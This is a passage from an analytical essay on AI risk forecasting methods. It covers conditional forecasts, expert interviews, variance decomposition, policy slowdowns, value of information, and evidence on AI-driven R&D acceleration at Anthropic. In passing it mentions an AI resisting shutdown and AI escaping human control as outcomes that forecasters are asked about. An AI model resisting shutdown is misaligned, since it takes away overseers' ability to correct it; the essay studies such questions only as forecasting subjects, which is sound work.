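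Blake's estimate hardly moves whether the answer is yes or no. The gap narrows because the answer will probably be no, which would make Yael less worried. But the consistency check requires Yael's conditional forecasts to average 22.9%, weighted by the probability Yael gives each answer. The expected gap would therefore still be 22.7 points at Yael's 31.5% probability of a yes, and 20.9 points at Blake's 15%. The pair should converge only to the extent that Yael is overestimating the chance of a yes.

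The same reasoning explains why answering some questions should widen disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and saw a 20% chance that the named safety researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, saw a 1% chance that the researchers would do this and would keep the same estimate if they did. Combining the two forecasts gives a probability of about 5%, so Riley will probably become more worried, and the expected gap between them grows from 30 percentage points to about 33. This question is the one expected to be most informative for the concerned group by 2030, and it should also widen the disagreement most.

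### Disagreement about the longer term

Answering any one of these questions would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Some of it is about what happens after 2030, and even after 2100. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

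They also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a very low level of well-being.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The two groups' totals are much closer than their forecasts for this century. The sceptics' total is 30% if calculated from the last row and about 40% from the other three. The two figures differ because medians need not add up to 100%. On this evidence, the groups disagree more about when AI will do great harm than about whether it ever will.

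That reading has limits because the wider set includes outcomes much milder than extinction, and nobody has a track record on thousand-year forecasts. The groups also still disagreed widely about severe harm this century. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

Some of the disagreement was about how to reason rather than about AI. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary suggested that this may not be a difference in temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it. Another replied that if such an argument doesn't persuade people with a good forecasting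 record, that is strong evidence against it.

### How far to trust conditional forecasts

The answers could change a lot with more thought. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said these disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate if the disasters did not happen. People may also misjudge how events will change their estimates. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because politicians had started to pay attention.

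A median can also hide opposite views. Of the 22 participants, ten thought that world growth above 15% would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four saw no effect. Vincent, who was concerned, took such growth as a sign that AI had become very powerful, and would put the risk at 60% with it and 14% without it. Stella, also concerned, pointed out that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so the growth would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI. Stella would put the risk at 1% with it and 20% without it. Learning the answer would be highly informative to both but would leave them further apart.

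Conditional forecasts do not measure cause and effect. A forecaster might expect more danger in a world where the US has regulated AI strictly, because frightening events may have prompted the rules. A question with a high score is therefore worth watching, but a government that changed the outcome would not necessarily change the danger.

### Conditional trees

The adversarial collaboration got most of its question ideas from its own forecasters. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews with experts could produce better questions. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. Interviewees could judge an event's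 likelihood on the assumption that an earlier event in the tree had happened, so an interview could follow a chain of events that looks very unlikely today.

The researchers turned the results into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters made conditional forecasts on them. They then compared 13 of the questions with ten AI questions from two public forecasting websites, chosen because the most people had answered them. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten website questions. These were the top three in each set:

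| Question | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|
| **From interviews** | |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems restrict many people's money, movement or rights | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| **From forecasting websites** | |
| Success of "superalignment", the effort to align superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on whether AI passes the Turing test | 0.27% |
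| Brain emulation | 0.23% |

Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the others (p = .025). If the two kinds of question were equally informative, a difference this large would appear by chance in about one in 40 studies. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, those from the interviews were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. A strict correction for making two comparisons would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .025, which the 2030 result only just meets.

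The ratio of nine is much less certain than the direction of the difference, because with eight raters, one person can determine an average. If a single rater had scored the top question at 51% and the other seven had scored it at zero, the average would still be about 6.3%. The comparison also favored the 13 interview questions, which had already been filtered. People answer questions on forecasting websites for many reasons, and few of those questions were written to help predict human extinction.

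The raters were also relatively sceptical about AI risk. Both experts and superforecasters found questions about concrete harms informative, but in a small sample, the experts placed more value on questions about whether AI is aligned (reliably pursues the goals people intend). A panel of experts might therefore have ranked the 75 questions differently.

The interviews turned up subjects that were less common on the websites. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the interview topics and 7% of the website topics. For alignment, the shares were 20% and 12%. This finding doesn't depend on the eight raters. But the method takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews, one or two questions per interview, and help from language models.

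### Mapping the debate before asking for numbers

A conditional forecast relies on everyone understanding the question in the same way. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project started by checking this, because the team wanted to learn how experts understood the subject before asking them for any probabilities. The project aimed to diagram the hypotheses that people argue about and the links between them, then use software to calculate the probability of various disasters from the diagram.

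It adapted a method called pile sorting from anthropology and sociology, which works as follows:

1. The interviewer gives an expert a set of cards, each with a term from AI safety on it.
2. The expert groups the cards in whatever way seems useful, and explains the choices aloud. Experts can add missing terms, or copy a card that belongs in two groups.
3. The interviewer asks what the terms mean, how the groups are related, and whether other experts would agree.
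4. The team compares the groupings and explanations of different experts to find where their concepts conflict.

A forecast date for high-level machine intelligence means little if half the panel defines the term differently or thinks the concept makes no sense. The team also gave the example of whether "mesa-optimisers" will emerge. These are trained AI systems that develop their own goals and search for ways to achieve them. Researchers dispute the definition, and people who aren't already worried about the problem may not be able to answer. If they can't, a survey would mostly reflect the views of those who are worried.

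Sorting cards can also distinguish two kinds of disagreement. Two experts may agree on how AI will develop and differ only on a number, such as the chance of superintelligence by 2030. Or they may disagree on how AI will develop. For example, one may think AI will be aligned by default, while the other thinks hardly any possible AI would be. Averaging their probabilities makes sense in the first case, but in the second it can produce a forecast that fits neither expert's view.

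When the project team described the plan, it had tried pile sorting only among its own members and had not settled on a way to summarise the results. There is therefore no evidence yet that the method finds disputes that an ordinary conversation would miss.

### What each approach can find

Sensitivity analysis can measure interactions between inputs, but only for inputs in the model. Conditional forecasts can cover anything that people can put into words, including wars, laws and changes of mind. However, the adversarial collaboration scored its questions one at a time. Its scores are like first-order indices without total indices, so nobody knows how much several answers would explain together. If ten cruxes would each remove 5% of a disagreement, all ten might remove half of it, or little more than 5% if they all depend on how fast AI improves.

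The two FRI methods also suit different purposes. Unlike separate interviews with experts, bringing opponents together can show which answers would narrow their dispute. Interviews are better for finding questions that nobody has thought to ask, and a chain of conditions can lead experts to consider events they would dismiss as too unlikely in a ten-minute forecast.

Neither method can easily detect when people understand a question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. A concerned participant might imagine an AI that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless case that only technically counts. Their conditional forecasts would then differ widely, and the scores would suggest that they disagree about what such an event means for the risk. They might agree if they had the same event in mind. Pile sorting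 could reveal the misunderstanding before anyone gives a probability.

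## How the ranking changes with time horizon and scenario

An input that dominates the forecast for one deadline may have no effect on the forecast for another. The example in which a milestone is G/r years away illustrates this. The remaining gap in effective compute, G, is 2 or 6 orders of magnitude, and yearly progress, r, is 0.5 or 1 order of magnitude, so the milestone is 2, 4, 6 or 12 years away with equal probability. If the forecast is the number of years until the milestone, G alone accounts for 64% of the variance, r for 29%, and their interaction for 7%.

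### Deadlines

When someone only needs to know whether the milestone will arrive by a certain deadline, each case counts as 1 if the milestone arrives in time and 0 otherwise.

| Deadline | Cases that meet it | G alone | r alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 years | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 years | 2 and 4 years | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 years | 2, 4 and 6 years | 33% | 33% | 33% |

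With a five-year deadline, the milestone arrives in time if the gap G is small (after 2 or 4 years) and too late if G is large (after 6 or 12 years). The rate of progress r changes the arrival date but not whether the milestone meets the deadline, so learning r would not help predict that, even for someone who already knew G.

Only the 12-year case, which combines a large gap with slow progress, misses the eight-year deadline. The chance of meeting the deadline is 75%, so the variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 3/16. Learning G would move that chance to 100% or 50%. Both are 25 percentage points from 75%, which gives a variance of 1/16, a third of the total. Learning r would have the same effect. The last third is interaction, because the rate matters only if the gap is large. The variance for the three-year deadline splits the same way, since only a small gap combined with fast progress can meet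 it.

The shares jump abruptly because each input has only two values. If G and r can take any value between their limits, spread evenly on a log scale, G alone accounts for 58% of the variance with a five-year deadline and 32% with an eight-year one. The interaction's share grows from 29% to 53%, and the share from r alone grows from 13% to 15%.

Interactions between factors tend to matter most for very early and very late dates, because those dates usually require several factors to push in the same direction. In Kwa's model for METR, for example, interactions matter most for dates after 2036.

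### The climate precedent

Climate scientists have measured how such a ranking changes over a century. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used temperature predictions from 15 global climate models, each run with high, medium and low greenhouse gas emissions. They fitted a smooth curve to each prediction and divided the variance into three parts:

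- **Natural variability:** the fluctuations of each prediction around its own smooth curve.
- **Model differences:** the spread of the curves that different models give for the same emissions.
- **Emissions scenarios:** the spread between the average curves for the three levels of emissions.

For the first decade, natural variability accounts for 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model differences dominate almost everywhere. By the ninth, the emissions scenario is the largest source over much of the globe, though model differences still contribute more at high latitudes.

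The order changes because the three sources of uncertainty grow at different rates. Natural variability stays about the same size, so its share shrinks as the others grow. Projections from models that respond differently to greenhouse gases diverge as the gases build up. Emissions scenarios start from the same present and take decades to have much effect, so all three scenarios gave nearly the same temperatures until about 2025. Natural variability also has a larger share for a small region such as the British Isles than for the whole globe, where local fluctuations partly cancel out.

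The equivalent order for AI would be chance events, then disagreement about how the economy responds, then the choices of governments and companies, though the analogy is weak in several ways.

The climate responds slowly to a change in emissions, but a government could slow AI progress within months by restricting chips or large training runs. Policy could therefore be the largest source of uncertainty about AI capabilities from the start. The ranking from climate forecasts may fit AI's economic effects better, because adoption takes time.

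Hawkins and Sutton also assume that their three sources do not interact, so the variances add up. In AI, early luck can compound. A company that happens to get more chips one year may have better AI to help with its research the next, whereas a warm year has little effect on the temperature decades later.

Finally, Hawkins and Sutton could give less weight to models that had misjudged the warming up to 2000. Analysts cannot weight takeoff models this way, because AI has not yet taken over AI research and gone on to superintelligence.

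### Experts' forecasts for 2030 and 2050

Karger and colleagues asked about both 2030 and 2050, so their survey can show whether the sources of uncertainty shift similarly. The next table combines the economists and the AI experts. "Own uncertainty" and "disagreement" are both within scenarios, and the last column is the sum of the two between-scenario parts.

| Outcome | Year | Own uncertainty | Disagreement | Between scenarios |
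|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2030 | 79.1% | 15.5% | 5.4% |
| | 2050 | 69.1% | 26.3% | 4.6% |
| Labour force participation | 2030 | 84.0% | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| | 2050 | 44.7% | 51.5% | 3.8% |
| Unemployment | 2030 | 81.8% | 14.7% | 3.5% |
| | 2050 | 71.5% | 27.8% | 0.7% |
| Median household income | 2030 | 90.3% | 9.4% | 0.3% |
| | 2050 | 67.1% | 32.8% | 0.1% |
| Wealth inequality | 2030 | 78.9% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
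| | 2050 | 79.2% | 18.7% | 2.1% |

Experts' own uncertainty makes up a smaller share of the variance in 2050 than in 2030 for most outcomes because disagreement between experts grows faster, not because the experts are more certain about 2050. For labour force participation, the percentage of adults who work or are looking for work, the variance from experts' own uncertainty grows by about 60% between 2030 and 2050, while the variance from disagreement grows elevenfold. The standard deviation of disagreement within scenarios rises from 1.5 percentage points to 4.9.

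A likely reason is that participation usually changes slowly. Forecasters can all start from today's rate of about 62% when forecasting 2030, but their forecasts for 2050 depend much more on their theory of how AI will affect jobs.

This looks like the first half of the climate pattern, in which differences between models overtake short-term fluctuations. The second half, in which differences between scenarios become the largest source of uncertainty, is missing. The economists do expect the effect of AI progress to grow. Their median participation forecasts under slow and rapid progress differ by 2.2 points in 2030 (61.5% and 59.3%) and by 4.2 points in 2050 (59.2% and 55.0%). But if rapid progress has a 12% chance, the 4.2-point gap adds only 0.12 × 0.88 × 4.2², or about 1.9, to a total variance of 45.

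The survey's design also lowers the scenarios' share, because the scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030 even when the question is about 2050. Suppose Ruth and Omar both assume slow progress until 2030, but Ruth expects AI to surge in the 2030s and Omar does not. Their 2050 forecasts will differ because they disagree about AI, but the difference will count as disagreement about economics. The 2050 results are therefore much weaker evidence than the 2030 results against Cunningham's view that forecasters disagree mainly about AI. A fairer test would use forecasts that assume a certain level of AI in, say, 2045.

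Disagreement within scenarios makes up similar shares of the variance in AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of participation in 2030 (15.5% and 15.4%), but very different shares for 2050 (61.7% and 25.4%). For economists, the 2050 share is 39.7%.

Individual AI experts and superforecasters are about equally uncertain, but the AI experts disagree more with one another. Within scenarios, the typical standard deviation of one person's forecast for 2050 is about 4 points in both groups. The AI experts' central forecasts, however, have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the superforecasters. A better understanding of AI evidently does not produce agreement about jobs, and superforecasters may agree more partly because they give more weight to historical trends.

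The exact figure for AI experts is uncertain because the comparison is based on a few dozen people, and because the analysts removed 24% of the AI experts' answers for 2050 as inconsistent, compared with 5% of the superforecasters'.

### Forecasts that assume rapid progress

Experts are less sure what will happen if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly or moderately. For GDP growth in 2030, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast is 1.95 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 1.38 in the slow/moderate one, compared with 1.50 overall. Learning that progress will be rapid would therefore widen the growth forecast by 30%, and learning that it will be slow or moderate would narrow the forecast by 8%. The rapid scenario has the wider spread for all five outcomes in the table, in both years and in every group of participants.

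One participant explained that rapid progress makes very high growth possible, through faster innovation and more automation. It also makes costly disruption more likely, because firms may have to replace equipment and AI may fail in complicated settings. The range of possible outcomes therefore widens in both directions.

The balance between uncertainty and disagreement also changes. The next table, calculated from Karger and colleagues' detailed results, gives the share of variance within each scenario that comes from disagreement among all experts.

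| Disagreement's share of variance | Slow/moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 15% | 24% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 24% | 44% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 9% | 39% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 54% | 52% |

Disagreement among experts is a minor source of uncertainty about participation in 2030 unless progress is rapid. The overall share of 13.7% doesn't show this difference because most experts consider rapid progress unlikely. Asking experts why they disagree about participation in 2030 would therefore help someone planning for rapid progress much more than someone planning for slow or moderate progress.

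The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so some of this disagreement must be about AI itself. The table is therefore better evidence of where forecasts diverge than of why they do.

### Stages in the AI Futures Model

In models of AI research, the important inputs change as AI becomes more capable. The AI Futures Project uses the same equations throughout its model, but describes three stages with different drivers:

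| Stage | Main drivers |
|---|---|
| Until an Automated Coder (AC) arrives | The effective compute that AC requires, and how quickly effective compute grows |
| From AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | How much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives, and how quickly it improves |
| From SAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find |

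Coding matters less after the first stage because AI can already write almost any program the company wants to test. The company then runs short of computing power for experiments, so it gains more from choosing better experiments than from writing code faster.

In the third stage, better taste speeds up research, which produces AI with better taste, but each further improvement takes more research. In the model, three inputs determine which effect is stronger: how much more the best human researchers get out of an experiment than the median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

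With Lifland's December 2025 settings, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs improvements in research taste in the median case. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before, and ten doublings would take 26 times as long as the first. But doublings get quicker in 38% of the simulations. In 17% of them, each doubling takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last, so ten doublings take no more than about 3.2 times as long as the first.

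As AC gets closer, the inputs for the later stages, such as research taste, deserve more attention. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update mentions preliminary results in which the AI model Opus 5 matched expert humans' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Because of this evaluation, Lifland slightly raised the estimate of how quickly taste improves.

Forecasting a later milestone can change the ranking even if the equations stay the same. In Kwa's model, β sets how quickly research gets harder. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 makes progress 5 times slower once software is 10 times as efficient as at the start, but about 126 times slower once it is 1,000 times as efficient. This may be another reason why β matters more in Kwa's forecast of 99% automation than in forecasts of AC, an earlier milestone.

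### How a late start slows takeoff

The stages also affect one another. One user of the AI Futures Model varied how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. ASI followed AC by 2.7 years when each doubling took 90% as long as the last, and by more than four years when every doubling took equally long.

This was puzzling because the model uses time horizons only to estimate when AC will arrive. A developer suggested that the setting was slowing takeoff by delaying its start. In the model, computing power grows more slowly in later years, so new chips speed up a late takeoff less. The test described earlier supports this explanation, since two different settings that delayed AC to about the same date gave equally long takeoffs. A later AC also makes automation rise more gradually with effective compute, but the developer guessed that this effect was smaller.

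The growth rate of computing power can greatly affect how long takeoff lasts. A stage of takeoff that needs ten times as much computing power for experiments takes 2.4 years if computing power grows 2.6-fold each year and 5.7 years if it grows 1.5-fold.

Early takeoffs also tend to be fast in the model for other reasons. Some inputs speed up research both before and after AC, and the developers assumed that coding ability and research taste tend to improve together. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than AC, arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in the group's earlier model, compared with 17% of all simulations.

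Kokotajlo doubts this link because, if AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have built up vast amounts of computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast. The model's result depends on how quickly computing power is growing when takeoff starts, while Kokotajlo's argument depends on how much there is. Nobody has settled which matters more, so a forecast of takeoff speed is easier to interpret if it comes with an assumed starting date.

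### Policy choices

Governments could change these dates as much as any technical input. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a verified slowdown that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

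An analyst could treat such a slowdown as one more uncertain input and average over it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance. To see how this would affect a ranking, suppose a slowdown in the G/r example would hold progress to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, whatever r would otherwise have been. The milestone would be 8 or 24 years away. The average would rise from 6 years to 16, a ten-year delay like the scenario's.

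| Chance of a slowdown | G alone | r alone | Slowdown alone | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 29% | – | 7% |
| 5% | 50% | 17% | 22% | 11% |
| 20% | 40% | 6% | 40% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | – | 0% |

Within the paper's range, the slowdown moves from a distant second to a tie for first without any new information about the technology. The averaged rankings also poorly describe both the future with a slowdown and the one without. r is worth studying if there is no slowdown, but it does not matter at all if there is one, because the agreement then sets the pace.

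The probability of a slowdown is also unstable. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. Forecasts may also affect this probability, since a government that expects superintelligence very soon may be more willing to act.

It is usually better to make a separate forecast for each policy. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Its documentation had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. The August version of the model also simulates the training of the leading AI system, so the group can forecast the effects of a policy that limits the computing power available for AI development.

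Separate forecasts are most useful to a government that is choosing the policy, because it can decide whether a slowdown happens. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five scenarios from the UK government, leaves out any action by that government so that officials can test policies against each scenario. An investor who cannot influence the decision still has to put a probability on it, but keeping the forecasts separate until the last step lets the investor update that probability without redoing the forecasts.

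Hawkins and Sutton make a similar distinction, saying that climate science can reduce only the uncertainty from natural variability and model differences. Future emissions depend on what people decide to do. Their calculation still gives the three emissions scenarios equal weight, so the share of uncertainty attributed to scenarios depends partly on which ones they included.

Governments often act in response to events, so the wording of a policy question matters. If experts forecast the economy "given a slowdown", some may imagine that a disaster prompted it, and their answers will mix the effects of the disaster with those of the policy. Karger and colleagues avoided this by asking only for the effect of each policy, regardless of what led to its adoption. They asked both with and without assuming rapid AI progress. The median economist expected a retraining programme for displaced workers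 to raise labour force participation in 2030 by 0.5 points in general and by 1 point if progress is rapid.

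## How rankings are used to choose research

An input with a large share of the variance is worth studying only if learning more about it could change a decision. An analyst can calculate the value of that information from the decision's costs and benefits.

### What an answer is worth to a decision

Suppose a government can prepare for the milestone in the G/r example, which is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6 or 12 years away. Preparation costs 3 units and brings a benefit of 10 if the milestone arrives within five years, or 0 if it arrives later. The chance of arrival within five years is 50%, so preparing now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3, or 2, on average. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the government should prepare.

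The government could do better if it first learned the remaining gap in effective compute, G. If the gap is small, the milestone arrives in time, and preparing is worth 7. If the gap is large, the milestone arrives too late, so the government spends nothing and the value is 0. The average is 3.5, which is 1.5 more than the value of acting now.

This 1.5 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) about G. For any input X, it is

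EVPI(X) = E[max over a of E(V | a, X)] − max over a of E(V | a)

Here a is an action and V is its payoff. The first term is the average payoff from taking the best action for each possible value of X. The second term is the payoff from the best action without learning X. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns X can always ignore it.

The chance of arrival within five years is 50% whether the rate of progress, r, is high or low, so the government prepares either way. Learning r is therefore worth nothing to this government, even though r explains 29% of the variance in the arrival date.

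That would change if r were evidence about G. With the correlation of −0.5 used earlier, learning that progress is slow would cut the chance of a small gap to 25%. Preparing would then lose 0.5 on average, so the government would not prepare, and learning r would be worth 0.25.

The results also depend on the deadline, which is the date by which the milestone must arrive for preparation to be worthwhile. In the next table, the inputs are independent again and only the deadline changes.

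| Deadline | Best choice now | Learning G adds | Learning r adds | Learning both adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Do nothing, worth 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 5 years | Prepare, worth 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 8 years | Prepare, worth 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

With an eight-year deadline, neither answer is worth anything alone, because bad news about one input still leaves a 50% chance that the milestone arrives in time, which is enough to justify preparing. Only someone who knows both inputs can identify the 12-year case, in which preparation is wasted. A funder who scored the two studies separately would reject both, even if together they cost less than 0.75.

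### Studies that can be wrong

Most studies give an imperfect answer. The expected value of sample information is the average payoff from deciding after seeing a study's result, minus the payoff from the best decision without it.

In the five-year deadline example, a study might identify the size of the gap correctly 80% of the time. If it reports a small gap, preparing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 3, or 5. If it reports a large gap, preparing would lose 1, so the government does nothing. The average is 2.5, which is 0.5 more than without the study, so the study is worth a third as much as a perfect answer.

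A study that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because there is still a 30% chance that the gap is small after the study reports a large one. At those odds, the expected benefit of preparing only equals the cost. The study would still remove about 10% of the variance in the arrival date.

These values also depend on what the experts believed beforehand. If they were 95% sure that the gap was small, a perfect answer would seem to be worth only 0.15 instead of 1.5. Overconfident experts therefore make research look less valuable than it is.

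### Cost, time and whether anyone can measure it

A study of the gap has to cost less than it is worth and finish in time. Suppose a perfect answer takes three years. If the milestone arrives after two years, the answer comes too late. Waiting helps only in the four-year case, which has a probability of 25%, so waiting is worth 1.75 even if a year is enough time to prepare. Preparing now is worth 2, so the government should prepare without waiting for the answer.

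Some inputs are also hard to measure regardless of budget, and uplift is becoming one of them. METR (2026) was running an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, but concluded in February that the new data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from it, so the estimate is likely too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure time properly when developers ran several AI agents at once. These problems will probably get worse as AI tools improve.

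In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa proposes several other ways to estimate two of the model's inputs.

| Input | Proposed measurements |
|---|---|
| Share of research tasks automated now | Transcripts of real work with coding agents, scored for success and difficulty; randomised trials of uplift; asking staff at AI companies |
| How quickly automation rises with capability (v) | Repeated uplift studies; giving older AI models the tasks people now give to newer ones; counting what gets automated each year; estimating the mix of real tasks and applying time horizons to it |

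The list does not match the ranking very well. It includes the current share, which has only a modest effect on the date, but omits diminishing returns to software research, which have a large effect. Kwa does name the measurement of algorithmic progress as a key uncertainty.

METR has tried some of these methods. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts from METR's technical staff. Deng divided the estimated time a task would take without AI by the time spent on it with AI (METR, 2026). The time spent with AI was estimated by counting ten-minute windows in which the person typed something. METR treats the result as an upper limit on productivity gains because people often give AI jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and the time "saved" on those jobs is not a real saving.

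Surveys are cheaper, but the answers depend on the question. When METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work, they reported a median speed-up of 3x but a median increase in the value of their work of between 1.4x and 2x. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. By these estimates, the gain above 1x more than tripled in the first year, from 0.3 to 1, but respondents expected it to grow by only half in the next.

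METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report that February. METR considered the results weak evidence because of the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys.

Kwa (2026) tried to infer uplift from the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed, and the assumption is easy to doubt, since AI can write long-winded code with almost no human effort.

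Better measurements would probably be worth having. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* predicts that credible data on uplift inside AI companies would change even the forecasts of people who doubt that AI will become extremely capable within ten years. It calls getting such data "hard but doable".

### The August 2026 update

The AI Futures Project made a similar change to the evidence it used. Its time-horizon method left too much uncertainty, partly because nobody knew whether any finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder (AC). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other anchors for the AC requirement, coding uplift and revenue.

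Their simple version of the uplift method subtracts 1 from today's uplift to get the gain from AI, then assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a steady pace until it reaches the level for AC. Kokotajlo's median estimates for the three inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for AC. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

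Changing one input at a time shows what matters in this version:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

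Uncertainty about the definition of AC now moves the forecast date by less than four months, while uncertainty about today's uplift moves it by more than two and a half years. The new method has therefore made measuring today's uplift much more valuable.

The doubling time comes partly from staff surveys at Anthropic, in which average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to 3.5 months because the later survey covered Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Staff probably overestimate their uplift, but if they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers.

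All three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, but the forecasts remained wide. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10% chance after October 2070. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, and the corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030. The group said its timelines had become only slightly shorter.

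### METR's estimate of acceleration

Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on computing power, algorithms and the volume of code, and held about 15 interviews. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) The main public evidence is Anthropic's own capabilities index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

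Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI use as the cause, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

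If progress is twice as fast as before and 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast when the 80% is calculated on a log scale (2^0.8), or 1.8 times as fast when it is calculated as a share of the increase. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. Making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on things other than labour, such as computing power for experiments.

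### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. Even people who saw the evidence had trouble interpreting it, and Chan and Huamani mention disagreements within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

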